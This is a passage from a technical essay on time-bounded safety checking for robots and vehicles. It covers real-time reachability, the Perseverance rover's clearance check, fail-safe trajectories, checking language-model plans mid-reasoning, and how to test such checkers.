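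A robot with a fixed control cycle has a known deadline, so it can avoid this overhead if it can predict how long a run will take. Unlike most anytime algorithms, a safety checker can also stop at the first set that contains no forbidden states. With the wall at 1.3 metres, it stops after the third run, and a more precise bound would not change the verdict.

### Refining the set while the robot moves

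*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) applies this idea to Simplex designs, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. In every cycle, the robot must check whether the simple controller could still recover if the complex one stayed in control for one more cycle.

The test case was an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. Engineers had previously computed an ellipsoid, a stretched ball of states from which the simple controller always recovers, and let the complex controller work only within it. This is safe, but the ellipsoid leaves out many recoverable states, partly because of its shape and partly because it excludes any state in which the motor would reach its maximum force.

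Simulating every state in advance isn't practical for larger systems. With 100 values for each of 11 quantities and a microsecond per simulation, it would take 317 million years.

Bak and colleagues kept the ellipsoid but let the pendulum leave it, as long as a calculation shows that the simple controller would bring it back without breaking any constraint on the way. The calculation needs only a short horizon because the ellipsoid is a safe place to end. It encloses the possible states in a box and works like this:

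1. Start with a box around the current state.
2. For each face of the box, find a bound on how fast it can move outwards or inwards.
3. Move every face by the greatest distance it could cover in one time step. Shorten the step if the bounds might stop being valid before it ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the boxes reach the horizon.
5. If there is time left, halve the time step and start again.

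Boxes are quick to compute, but they fit badly around a set that is turning or slanted. The excess grows with each step, so the method suits short horizons.

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the usable region for the pendulum grew by 227%, and that simulations suggested a best possible gain of 247%. It also proves that the combined design is safe. A longer version with the same title (2016) describes the region as "over twice as large", so 227% may be the new size as a percentage of the old, not the increase. Either way, the method achieved most of the gain that the simulations suggested was possible. The longer version also reports that the calculation ran on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are very small, cheap chips.

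### A racing car with 25 milliseconds to decide

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used the method on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They set the checker to cover the next second of motion, based on how long the car took to stop. It could run for 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control cycle. It started with 10 time steps and doubled the number in each pass, then checked whether the car's reachable set overlapped with the walls, the obstacles or the reachable sets of other cars. They assumed that the other cars would keep their speed and direction.

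Each pass takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so this is close to the doubling schedule above. The checker estimates how long the next pass will take and doesn't start it if there is too little time left. An unfinished pass would be useless, since a collision could lie in the part not yet computed.

On the car's own computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2, the checker took about 10 milliseconds on average and completed about eight passes. It missed its 25-millisecond deadline in at most 0.03% of cycles on average. With a 10-millisecond budget, it missed up to 1.6%. On the laptop used for the simulations, it missed almost 3% even with 25 milliseconds. Both computers ran ordinary Linux, which can't guarantee that a program gets the processor in time.

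The effect on collisions varied by controller. Musau and colleagues ran five simulated one-minute races for each combination of controller, speed and traffic. A controller that followed the middle of the track collided in 40% to 100% of the races with obstacles, depending on the set-up, but never collided when the checker and a backup controller were added. A neural network that steered from camera images improved less. In its worst set-up, it still collided in 80% of races, down from 100%.

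At the lowest speed, a third controller, which steers towards the largest gap, had no collisions on its own, but with the checker switched on it collided in every race in one traffic set-up. The other cars may have run into it, because they drove at 0.5 metres per second while the backup controller drove at no more than 0.3. Nobody had verified the backup controller, so the car could still do something dangerous after a correct rejection. Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions in later experiments by looking much further ahead, but the backup controller then drove much more of the time.

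Uncertainty about the car also reduced how often the complex controller could drive. It could drive 80% of the time when the checker treated the car's parameters as exact, 56% when the checker allowed for 25% uncertainty, and 38% when the checker allowed for 45%. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the 38% fell to 1.6%, because the reachable set had become enormous. More computing time can't fix this, because refinement removes only calculation error. A car with uncertain brakes really might end up in many different places, and only better measurements can narrow them down.

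### Predicting how long a refinement takes

For some machines, missing the deadline in one cycle out of a hundred is too often. Lübke and Schupp (2021) therefore turned the method back into a contract algorithm in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*. A single number sets the precision and limits how many times the main loop runs, so engineers can calculate the longest time a check could take. The robot can then choose a precision that fits the time it has left. The shortest guaranteed time in the paper is 32.861 milliseconds, on an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor. That exceeds the racing car's limit of 25 milliseconds, but the car has a much faster computer.

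Measuring is less rigorous than calculating a guaranteed limit, but it is easier. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) extended the method to groups of robots, each of which computes its own reachable set and uses any leftover time to halve the step. In a swarm, the robots also need time to compare their sets with one another, so a check that takes too long can use up the time for the comparison. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) addresses this with a formula fitted to measurements on a Raspberry Pi. The time for n passes is about

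416.8 × e^(0.6537n) microseconds

plus 5% as a buffer. Three passes should therefore take 3.1 milliseconds and four should take 6.0, so with a target of 5 milliseconds the robot should stop after three. Before, the robots only checked whether any time was left, and the slowest computation overshot the target by 10 milliseconds. With the formula, it came within 1 millisecond of the target.

A checker can also save time by refining its approximation only where the safety check fails. For robots with linear equations of motion, *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) does this by shortening the time step, so steps stay long in open space and become short near obstacles. If the step falls below a minimum, the checker reports that it could not verify the plan. The checker also computes how far the set of reachable states extends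 only in the directions of the safe region's boundaries, which is all the safety check requires.

The same kind of refinement works for the unsafe region, the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) divides the possible states into cells and computes an over-approximation of that region, which becomes more accurate as the cells get smaller. In the model, a robot outside the over-approximation can still avoid failure.

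*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes current Simplex designs as either computing the sets while the robot moves, which burdens its processor, or using stored sets that are too cautious.

### The worst case for every wheel

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), the check that NASA built into the Perseverance rover's navigation software before launch. The rover's processor is so slow that refinement was hardly an option, so ACE computes one cautious bound in a single pass.

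The rover has six wheels on jointed arms and can drive over a rock if its belly is high enough. To predict the belly's height exactly, a program has to work out how all six wheels settle on uneven ground, using repeated approximation that takes longer on rougher ground. Software for earlier rovers avoided this calculation by treating the rover as a point and enlarging every obstacle by the rover's radius. This is safe, but it forbids driving over any rock that counts as an obstacle, even one that would fit under the belly.

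ACE works in four steps:

1. For each wheel, mark a rectangle on the ground that contains every spot the wheel could touch.
2. Find the highest and lowest points of the ground in each rectangle.
3. Calculate the most extreme positions of the suspension and the body that these heights allow.
4. Reject the position if the belly could come too close to the ground, the body could tilt too far, a joint could leave its permitted range, or a wheel could drop too far.

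The third step takes little computation because the suspension moves steadily in one direction as a wheel rises. The extremes therefore occur when each wheel is at its highest or lowest point, so there are only eight combinations to check for the three wheels on one side.

For example, suppose a simplified rover has one front and one rear wheel. If the ground is between 0 and 20 centimetres high under the front wheel and between 0 and 4 centimetres high under the rear wheel, the middle of the body is raised by between 0 and 12 centimetres. If the belly sits 60 centimetres above flat ground and the rock under it is 45 centimetres high, the clearance is at least 15 centimetres. ACE doesn't need the exact points where the wheels touch the ground.

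One ACE check takes 10 to 15 milliseconds on the RAD750, the rover's processor, whatever the terrain. It takes 2 microseconds on a modern laptop or desktop chip. Otsu and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable on the RAD750 and don't report how long it takes.

They don't report what share of passable ground ACE rejects, but they did measure how these rejections affect driving. They generated 20 maps for each of four rock densities, and three planners searched each map for a path to a point 20 metres away. The planners differed only in how they checked for collisions, so any failure must have come from rejecting passable ground. The table gives the share of ground covered by rocks and, where reported, how much longer the paths were than a straight line.

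| Ground covered by rocks | Older method | ACE | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% success, paths 33% longer | At least 95% success, almost straight | 100% success, almost straight |
| 15% | No success | At least 95% success, 12% longer | 100% success, almost straight |
| 20% | No success | Much lower success, 33% longer | 100% success, 3% longer |

So ACE's caution restricts the rover little at moderate rock densities but a lot in dense rock fields. Rocks typically cover less than 15% of the ground in Jezero crater, the planned landing site, and the rover could usually drive around denser patches. ACE therefore suited this mission, though it might not suit another.

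Most false alarms occur when a wheel's rectangle contains a large rock that the wheel doesn't drive over. In one simulation, ACE allowed for a forward or backward tilt of about 10 degrees when the real tilt was about 1. Otsu and colleagues see a benefit in the false alarms, because a planner that avoids the places where they occur chooses less risky paths.

In simulations with a perfect map of the ground, the true state always stayed within ACE's bounds, but with real cameras it sometimes fell outside them. On a test rover that drove 130 metres, 98.74% of the measurements were within the bounds, and the clearance was up to 1.2 centimetres less than ACE had predicted. The cause was errors in the height map, and an over-approximation covers only the errors that its designer has included. Assuming that every height could be wrong by 15 millimetres brought all the measurements within the bounds,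 but it also caused more false alarms.

### Checking a plan before the model has finished it

A language model that reasons before it answers also uses extra computing time to improve a plan, but it isn't a reliable anytime algorithm because it may find a good plan, keep reasoning and replace it with a bad one. In a domain where a lift carries passengers between floors, Xu and colleagues found that their largest model had reached a valid plan at some point in 84.4% of its failed attempts.

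Their system, SafeInferCom, checks the plan while the model is still reasoning. It watches for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction. At up to 20 such points, it pauses the model, saves its state and has it write down the list of actions that its reasoning so far implies. A formal verifier checks the list, and SafeInferCom then does one of four things:

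- If the plan is valid, it stops the model and returns the plan.
- If the plan is safe but doesn't reach the goal yet, it lets the model continue.
- If the plan is unsafe, it tells the model which action fails and why.
- If the same error appears at three checkpoints in a row, it tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 planning problems, using three versions of an older reasoning model (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). They compared it with a single attempt and with ordinary refinement, in which the verifier checks only finished plans and the model gets up to three attempts. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of problems solved, and the last two give times for the largest model. One run in twenty took longer than the time in the last column.

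| Method | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | Average time | Slow runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 | 132 s | 276 s |
| Refinement | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 | 151 s | 329 s |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 | 130 s | 357 s |
| Both combined | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 116 s | 288 s |

Much of the gain comes from stopping the model at its first valid plan. When SafeInferCom did only this, without giving feedback, the largest model's success rate still rose from 82.8% to 88.6%. Feedback added the rest of the gain and roughly halved the time the largest model needed to correct an unsafe draft, from 3.88 checkpoints to 1.99. In these benchmarks, most "unsafe" actions are ones that can't be carried out, so this is an improvement in safety only in that narrow sense.

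The model doesn't always write down its intermediate plan faithfully. In a sample of 128 checkpoints, the written plan matched the one people extracted from the reasoning 87.5% of the time. A mismatch can lead to misleading feedback, but it can't make an invalid plan pass at a checkpoint, because SafeInferCom returns the same written plan that the verifier approved.

A conventional planner, Fast Downward, solved all 500 problems, so tasks already written in a planning language don't need a language model. SafeInferCom is more useful where a program can check plans but no ready-made planner exists, as in VirtualHome, a simulated household. There it raised the medium-sized model's success rate from 20% to 59%, while the model's output more than tripled in length.

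The extra work falls mainly on the hard problems. For the largest model, SafeInferCom cut the median run time from 110 to 96 seconds, but one run in twenty now took almost six minutes or more.

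## Setting the deadline and deciding what the robot does when it passes

A moving robot can rarely spend six minutes on a plan. The time available depends on its speed and how much clear floor is ahead.

Suppose the delivery cart drives at speed v towards an obstacle d metres away. It brakes at b metres per second squared, and the brakes respond ℓ seconds after the command. As in the stopping-distance proof, it needs v²/2b metres to stop. It can use up the rest of the distance while it waits for a verdict, so the check may take at most

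T = (d − v²/2b) / v − ℓ

seconds. If a person is walking towards the cart at speed w, the gap closes at v + w, and the person covers another wv/b metres while the cart brakes. The limit is then

T = (d − v²/2b − wv/b) / (v + w) − ℓ

The table uses d = 3 metres, b = 1 m/s² and ℓ = 0.1 seconds.

| Speed of the cart | Distance to brake | Time for the check | The same, with a person approaching at 1 m/s |
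|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.125 m | 1.15 s | 0.05 s |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.4 s | 0.65 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.125 m | 5.65 s | 1.48 s |

VIRF often needs about 3 seconds to check a kitchen plan. That is short enough only at the slowest of these speeds, and it is too long at all of them if a person is approaching.

The clock has to start when the sensors measure the 3 metres, not when the check begins. If the camera image is already 0.3 seconds old when the checker starts, a cart at 1 m/s has 2.1 seconds left instead of 2.4. The designer should also subtract the few tens of milliseconds by which a software timer can overshoot.

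Gentle braking also leaves the checker less time. If the cart carries soup and brakes at only 0.5 m/s², its time limit at 1 m/s falls from 2.4 to 1.9 seconds. The cart also takes two seconds to stop instead of one, so the checker has to predict other people's movements further ahead, which makes it reject more plans. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same problem for cars and uses a compromise emergency deceleration of 4 m/s², which is firm but well below what good tyres allow.

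### When the time runs out

Suppose the limit has passed and the checker is still running. The designer has roughly five options.

| Policy | What the checker must already have verified | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the new plan anyway | Nothing | The robot may enter a forbidden state |
| Stop | The braking path and the place where the robot comes to rest | Standing still isn't safe everywhere |
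| Keep to the last verified plan | That plan, including a safe ending | The plan runs out |
| Slow down to buy time | The slower motion and a stop at the end of it | The robot still uses up distance |
| Ask a person | Whatever the robot does while it waits | An answer can take minutes |

The first policy treats "unknown" as approval, so the check is no longer sound. Even if a planner has produced a thousand safe plans in a row, a plan whose check is still running at the deadline may well be riskier than average. With the step-by-step bounds on stopping distance, the plans that came closest to the wall took the most computing to approve.

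The other four can all be sound, but only if the robot has a "safe" verdict for its default before the deadline. Once the deadline has passed, there is no time to check anything else, and whatever the robot does next, including standing still, is itself a plan that could reach a forbidden state. A cart that brakes on a timeout without having checked the braking path is carrying out an unverified plan, though usually a better one than driving on.

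Slowing down can give the check much more time. At 1.5 m/s, the cart has 1.15 seconds before it has to brake. If it immediately slows to 0.5 m/s, it covers 0.15 metres before the brakes respond and 1 metre while slowing, which leaves 1.85 metres. It can then continue at the lower speed for another 3.35 seconds before it has to brake. That gives it 4.45 seconds in total, enough for the 3-second check. This only works if the cart slows down before it is clear whether the check will finish in time.

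### A way out attached to every plan

The most reliable arrangement is for the robot to keep to its last verified plan and for every verified plan to end in a safe state. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, worked this out for cars. Each planning cycle goes through these steps:

1. The car's ordinary planner proposes a motion. It can be any planner, including a neural network.
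2. A prediction program computes every place that other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules.
3. The checker finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment at which the car could still abandon the proposal and escape.
4. From that moment on, it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*. This is an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all the predicted places and ends in an *invariably safe* state, one from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.
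5. If all this succeeds, the car follows the proposal up to the time-to-react, with the fail-safe trajectory attached to the end. Otherwise it keeps the combination from the previous cycle.

Standing still in a suitable place is an invariably safe state. So is following another car from far enough behind to stop even if that car brakes as hard as it can.

The proof that the car stays safe forever is by induction over planning cycles. The car starts at a standstill and stays there unless the first proposal passes the check, in which case it follows that proposal. Suppose that in some later cycle the car is following a verified combination. If the next proposal passes in time, the car switches to a new verified combination. If the proposal fails or the check is still running, the car continues with its current combination, which leads to an invariably safe state. The car is therefore safe in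 the next cycle and, by the same argument, in every cycle after that.

A "safe" verdict that arrives late is useless in this scheme. Suppose the delivery cart has a verified plan to drive at 1 m/s for two more seconds and then brake. It starts a 3-second check of a new plan that continues at the same speed. After two seconds there is no verdict, so the cart brakes, and it has stopped by the time the verdict arrives a second later. That verdict applies to a cart that is still moving and is half a metre further on, so the checker has to start again from the cart's actual position and speed.

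The time-to-react can come later if the car is allowed to swerve. In the tests by Pek and Althoff, the car could brake at up to 4 m/s² with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it would need about 28 metres to stop. Moving 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane takes about 1.2 seconds at the permitted sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², and the car covers only 17 metres in that time. The program tries braking first, because passengers prefer it, and tries swerving if braking alone isn't enough. If it can't find a swerve either, the car carries out its previous fail-safe trajectory.

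### Test drives

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, the ordinary planner was deliberately made to drive dangerously, choosing random speeds and weaving from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle without reacting to it. The fail-safe trajectory began after seven seconds and stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the car swerved round a foam pedestrian and then stopped. The checks in these three experiments took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds.

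A test with a malicious planner shows that the car is safe whatever the planner proposes, but not how often the checker would interfere with a sensible planner. To measure that, Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving 17 kilometres to Munich in afternoon traffic and ran the checks on the recording. Of four drives, they reported the one with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks failed.

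They examined all 101 interventions by hand, and their percentages correspond to 47 justified interventions and 54 false alarms. In 26 of the justified cases, the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. Most of the false alarms came from right-of-way rules that the model didn't contain. Another 14 occurred because the numerical solver failed to find a fail-safe trajectory, probably because of rounding problems. These 14 show an advantage of the design, since a bug that stops the checker from finding an answer causes unnecessary braking rather than a collision. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%.

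*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) also reports tests of the approach on critical situations recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories in these tests, even with a planner that took no account of other road users. The paper proves "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everybody else obeys the traffic rules. A driver who runs a red light can still hit it. The prediction leaves out most illegal behaviour because a car that allowed for all of it could hardly ever move.

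Robot arms use the same induction with a simpler ending. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), every fail-safe trajectory brings the arm to a complete stop along the path it was already following, so it can resume the same movement once the person's hand is out of the way. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a full stop after one time step of the intended motion and repeats the check at every step. If a check fails, the robot carries out the last stop that passed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) states the assumption behind these methods: the robot starts in an invariably safe state and can reach one from anywhere, which isn't true of an arm that switches on with a person's hand already in its gripper.

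The fallback can also be a controller instead of a stored trajectory, as in a Simplex design. *SHARP* (2021) uses a backup policy that keeps the robot inside a set of safe states whatever the people around it do. A backup controller is always ready, so it can't time out, but someone has to compute its safe set beforehand. A fail-safe trajectory fits the current situation, but the robot has to find a new one in every cycle. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) gives a car several layers of fallback and requires each driving behaviour to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan.

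### An interrupted search has proved nothing

If a search runs out of time, the program has to record what happened, and a careless record can do lasting damage, as *SCOPE*, a planner for drones, shows.

A drone with a front-facing camera can't see directly above itself, so before it flies up through a hole in the ceiling, it must find places from which it can see the space it will pass through. *SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets the drone move only where it has already seen that its whole body, plus a margin, will fit. The planner draws an optimistic route to the goal, finds the first point on it that the drone hasn't cleared, and looks for a viewpoint from which to clear it. The best viewpoint may also lie beyond unseen space, in which case the planner must first clear a way to that viewpoint, and so on.

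To avoid going round in circles, the planner remembers which viewpoints and route points have turned out to be impossible. Suppose the only useful viewpoint is behind a pillar, and the search for a way there hits its time limit. If the planner recorded this as "impossible", it would not try that viewpoint again in the same search, and it might conclude that the goal is out of reach. SCOPE therefore has three outcomes:

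- It has found a movement through cleared space.
- It has searched every possibility and found none.
- It ran out of time, which Yuan and colleagues call an incomplete planning tick. Nothing goes on the list of impossible viewpoints.

These are a planner's versions of "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown", except that a wrong "impossible" would make the drone fail its mission rather than damage it. SCOPE can wait when a tick is incomplete because each trajectory it plans ends at rest, either at the goal or at a viewpoint in cleared space.

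Yuan and colleagues prove that the drone reaches its goal after finitely many rounds if a suitable sequence of observations exists, the sensor makes no mistakes and the search has unlimited time. A time limit violates the last condition, so the guarantee no longer holds, but the drone still reached the goal in all 100 of their simulated tasks. Two competing planners succeeded in 13 and 12 of 20 attempts in a room with a ceiling opening 3 metres wide, and in none and one when the opening was 1.5 metres wide.

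A safety check has to cover the motion the robot will carry out, and here the safety result has a small gap. The search works on a grid, and a second program smooths the grid path into a curve that the drone can fly. With the wider opening, the grid paths never entered uncleared space beyond harmless contact at cell edges, but the smoothed curve did in one of 20 runs. Yuan and colleagues point out that their safety proof covers the smoothed curve only if it stays inside the cleared region, which a final check could enforce.

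### How long an old plan stays good

A fail-safe check that takes 20 milliseconds can allow for everything that other road users might legally do while it runs. But a language model running on a robot's own computer can take most of a minute. In that time, a pedestrian could reach any point in the corridor, so a worst-case prediction would always make the robot stop immediately.

*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) studies a simulated robot that has to read signs, such as corridor closures, or work out where a delivery should go. When its language model, Qwen3-4B, answered immediately, the robot made a wrong decision in 25% of the missions with signs and 37% of the deliveries. With full reasoning, these rates fell to 1% and 2%. This is a strong reason to let the model think, but the designer then has to decide what the robot should do meanwhile.

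The robot follows its old plan until a *staleness deadline*, the last moment at which it can switch from driving to braking without coming too close to a wall or a person. To find the deadline, it tests braking times 0.2 seconds apart, up to 10 seconds ahead. For each one, it computes its own path with a margin on either side and draws a disc around each pedestrian's predicted position, using larger discs for predictions further ahead. The deadline is the latest braking time for which the path and the discs never overlap while the robot is moving. If even immediate braking fails this test, the robot still brakes immediately. A separate clock triggers the brakes whether or not the model has produced an answer, so the method doesn't need to limit how long the model runs.

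To size the discs, Iqbal compared predicted with actual paths in simulated scenes, took the worst error in each scene, and chose discs large enough to cover that error in all but a small fraction δ of the scenes. The margin round the robot's own path is set in the same way and leaves out a fraction ζ. In a new scene of the same kind, both margins hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ − ζ. The robot has to rely on this guarantee to move at all during a long wait. It is weaker than the guarantee for the BMW, which covers *every* legal movement, and it may not hold in a building where people run.

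The robot keeps moving while it checks the new route, so it can't switch as soon as the answer arrives. Instead, it schedules the switch for a fixed moment shortly afterwards, estimates the range of states it could be in by then, and checks the new route from each corner of that range. If the check finishes before that moment, the robot switches. If not, the old deadline still applies. This avoids the cart's problem of receiving a correct verdict about a place it has already left.

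In Iqbal's 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anything while it was moving. On a desktop computer, with the model limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) of thinking, the robot arrived late in 64% fewer sign missions when it kept driving until the deadline than when it stopped to think.

How long the robot could think depended on its computer. Full reasoning met all the targets on the desktop and on an idle Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots. When the Orin also had to process camera images, full reasoning made too many missions late. With that extra work, only the 256-token limit met the targets for signs, and it still took about 45 seconds of thinking. In live tests on the Orin, the check of the new route also came too late or failed two to seven times as often as in the recorded runs.

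If I were building the robot, I would worry most about the result for the robot at rest, which the headline figure leaves out because a robot at rest counts as passively safe.

 

Pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the main simulated missions and 32% of the live ones. The simulated people never step aside, so the rate with real people should be much lower. But if the robot is carrying a hot pan, contact while it is stopped should also be a forbidden state, so stopping in the middle of a corridor is no longer safe.

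### A cap on the planner that leaves safety intact

A time limit on the *checker* can leave plans unapproved, while a limit on the *planner* can make the whole mission fail without affecting safety. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated rover that follows a language model's plans to repair equipment and deliver cargo on the Moon.

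Their method separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. The rover may try a reversible action, such as picking up a part from where the records place it, unless it knows the action will fail. If the part isn't there, the rover loses some time. The two irreversible actions are removing a module from a unit that is switched on, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which then locks in place. The rover does these only after its own measurements or a reply from Earth has confirmed every precondition.

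Under the safety theorem, no irreversible action runs on a false precondition, provided that the measurements are correct and actions change only what the action model lists. The proof makes no assumption about the planner. The theorem holds even if the language model invents facts, proposes the same mistake forever or stops in mid-sentence, because nothing it writes counts as a measurement. Huang and colleagues could therefore stop each run after 200 planner calls or 80 robot actions without invalidating the theorem.

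They lose the guarantee of finishing. Under a second theorem, every run ends either with the goal confirmed or in a *certified hold*, a stop with a proof that some irreversible action can't safely go ahead for the rest of the mission. The theorem requires that there are no caps and that the planner always finds a valid plan if there is one. In 1,000 trials with an ideal planner and the success rate measured for the rover's actions, all runs reached the goal. With half that success rate, 991 reached it and nine hit the cap of 80 actions. Those nine ended without proof that the goal was out of reach, much like an incomplete tick in SCOPE.

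The language model did fairly well in place of the ideal planner. In 58 full simulations, the rover confirmed its goal 48 times and ended in a certified hold four times. In five runs it gave up because an item had fallen where the rover couldn't pick it up, and in one it completed the task but couldn't confirm that it had. The rover never took a hazardous action. A rule that allowed any action not known to be wrong led to eight hazardous actions in 36 runs, including six deliveries onto a stand that was already occupied.

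In the lunar missions, a question to Earth takes 308.5 seconds, nearly all of it for a flight controller to review the request. Earth sets after 925 seconds in most missions, so the rover has to ask within the first 616.5 seconds. In one run, the planner called for a question at 723.5 seconds. The reply would have come too late, so the rover went into a certified hold a tenth of a second later.

These times are too favorable, however, because the simulated clock was stopped during the language model's computation, which took 744 seconds in the median run. If the clock had kept running, many more requests would have missed the deadline. The rover would still have been safe, since it checks the deadline against the clock just before it acts, but it would have finished fewer repairs.

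### Where stopping is not safe

The methods above need a safe state that the robot can reach in time, and standing still often isn't one. A drone falls if it stops its motors, and a two-legged robot halfway through a step on a staircase falls if it freezes its joints. The walking robot has to put its foot down before it stops, so the shortest plan worth checking is a whole step that ends in a stable stance.

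In traffic, whether a robot can safely stop depends on where it is. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) tested a new backup action for a turn at a junction, with a zone where the robot must not stop. Both the original backup and the new one avoided all collisions in simulation, so a test that only counted collisions would not have distinguished them. On a motorway, stopping in the lane is itself dangerous. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model makes driving decisions, can instead end a plan by handing over to a separately verified cruise controller.

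For the delivery cart, the equivalent of a junction is a lane used by forklifts. If the lane is 4 metres wide and the cart is 1 metre long, crossing at 1 m/s takes 5 seconds. The cart must have a verified plan for all 5 seconds before it enters, so the deadline for that check is the last moment the cart can still stop short of the lane. Once the cart has entered, it should keep going if a check times out, because the checker has already verified the plan to cross.

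Even a quiet corridor is only safe for a while, because waiting also drains the cart's battery. The cart's fallback has to be returning to the charger, and it must leave door 5 with at least 5 units of battery left. A kitchen robot has a similar problem if it freezes with a pan on a lit burner. Its fallback should include turning off the heat, and the checker has to verify that action too.

### Safe but stuck

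A robot that always falls back safely can still make no progress. If every check takes 3 seconds and every verified plan lets the cart drive for only 2, the cart will brake before each result arrives. If a check times out and the cart repeats it with the same time limit, the check may keep timing out indefinitely.

Once the cart has stopped in a safe place, the original deadline no longer applies. The check can then run for 10 seconds or a minute, as long as nobody else's movements make the answer out of date. The cart can double the limit after each timeout, or request a plan that is easier to verify, such as a slower or shorter route. After a set number of failures, it should call a person. These measures affect only how soon the cart moves again, so the designer can tune them without proving anything new.

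More time doesn't always help a stuck robot. Huang and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which the rover had to confirm the preconditions of reversible actions as well. The rover hit the cap on planner calls in 328 trials with correct measurements. In 319 of these, it didn't know whether its gripper was empty or what it was holding. It needed an empty gripper to read a label, but it had to read a label to find a free spot where it could put the item down. An exhaustive search of 30 such situations found no way out of 29 of them. Under the less strict rule, which was just as safe, the rover never got stuck like this because it could try to put the item down on a spot that might be occupied. It is therefore worth checking whether the rules leave a stuck robot any permitted action before extending its deadline.

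## Testing a bounded checker and stating what it has shown

Before a warehouse relies on a bounded checker, someone has to measure how often it approves dangerous plans, how often it stops the robot unnecessarily, and how often it runs out of time. This requires test plans already known to be safe or unsafe in the model. The tester can easily make an unsafe plan by taking a safe one and deleting the step that removes the spoon from the oven, or by adding a lap that the battery can't cover. To confirm that other plans are safe, the tester can run a slower, trusted checker overnight.

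Each test then has one of six outcomes:

| | Verdict "safe" | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | Correct | False alarm | Needless fallback |
| Unsafe plan | Wrong approval | Correct | Fallback, no harm done |

Wrong approvals matter most, and they are best measured as a share of the unsafe plans tested, not of all approvals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test plans are unsafe, and the checker approves 900 safe plans and one unsafe one. About 0.1% of its approvals (1 in 901) were wrong, but it approved 2% of the unsafe plans (1 in 50). If the planner gets worse and half its plans are unsafe, we would expect about ten wrong approvals per 1,000 plans based on the 2% rate. Using the 0.1% rate, we would expect only about one, because that rate mostly reflects how rarely the old planner produced unsafe plans.

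When measuring a checker's speed, the slowest checks matter more than the average. If 995 checks take 10 milliseconds each and five take 2 seconds, the average is about 20 milliseconds, well under a deadline of 100 milliseconds, but the five slow checks still time out. At that 0.5% timeout rate, a cart that makes 1,000 checks a day has to use its fallback five times a day. The five timeouts may come in a row, since a crowded corridor can make every check slow until the crowd has gone.

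### What 3,000 tests without a mistake show

Suppose a checker has rejected or returned "unknown" for all of 3,000 unsafe test plans. If it really approves a fraction p of such plans, the chance of seeing no wrong approval in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the checker approves at most about one unsafe plan in a thousand. When a large number of tests produces no failures, dividing 3 by that number gives nearly the same answer.

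If 1% of the cart's 1,000 daily plans are unsafe, this bound still allows an average of one wrong approval every 100 days. It also applies only to plans like those tested. If the tester made all 3,000 by varying ten originals, the test may provide little evidence about an eleventh kind of plan. A proof that the checker's method is sound covers every plan in the model, so the main use of the test is to find bugs in the program that implements the method. If a supposedly sound checker wrongly approves even one plan, the developers should find the cause, fix it and repeat the test with new plans.

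### Bugs that only a limit can cause

A sound method can still produce wrong approvals if the software around it mishandles a timeout. Suppose a script starts a solver, kills it after two seconds and searches its output for the word "counterexample". The killed solver hasn't printed anything, so the script logs a pass. The tester can look for this kind of bug by running all the unsafe plans with a time limit that is far too short, such as one millisecond, and checking that none of them is reported as "safe".

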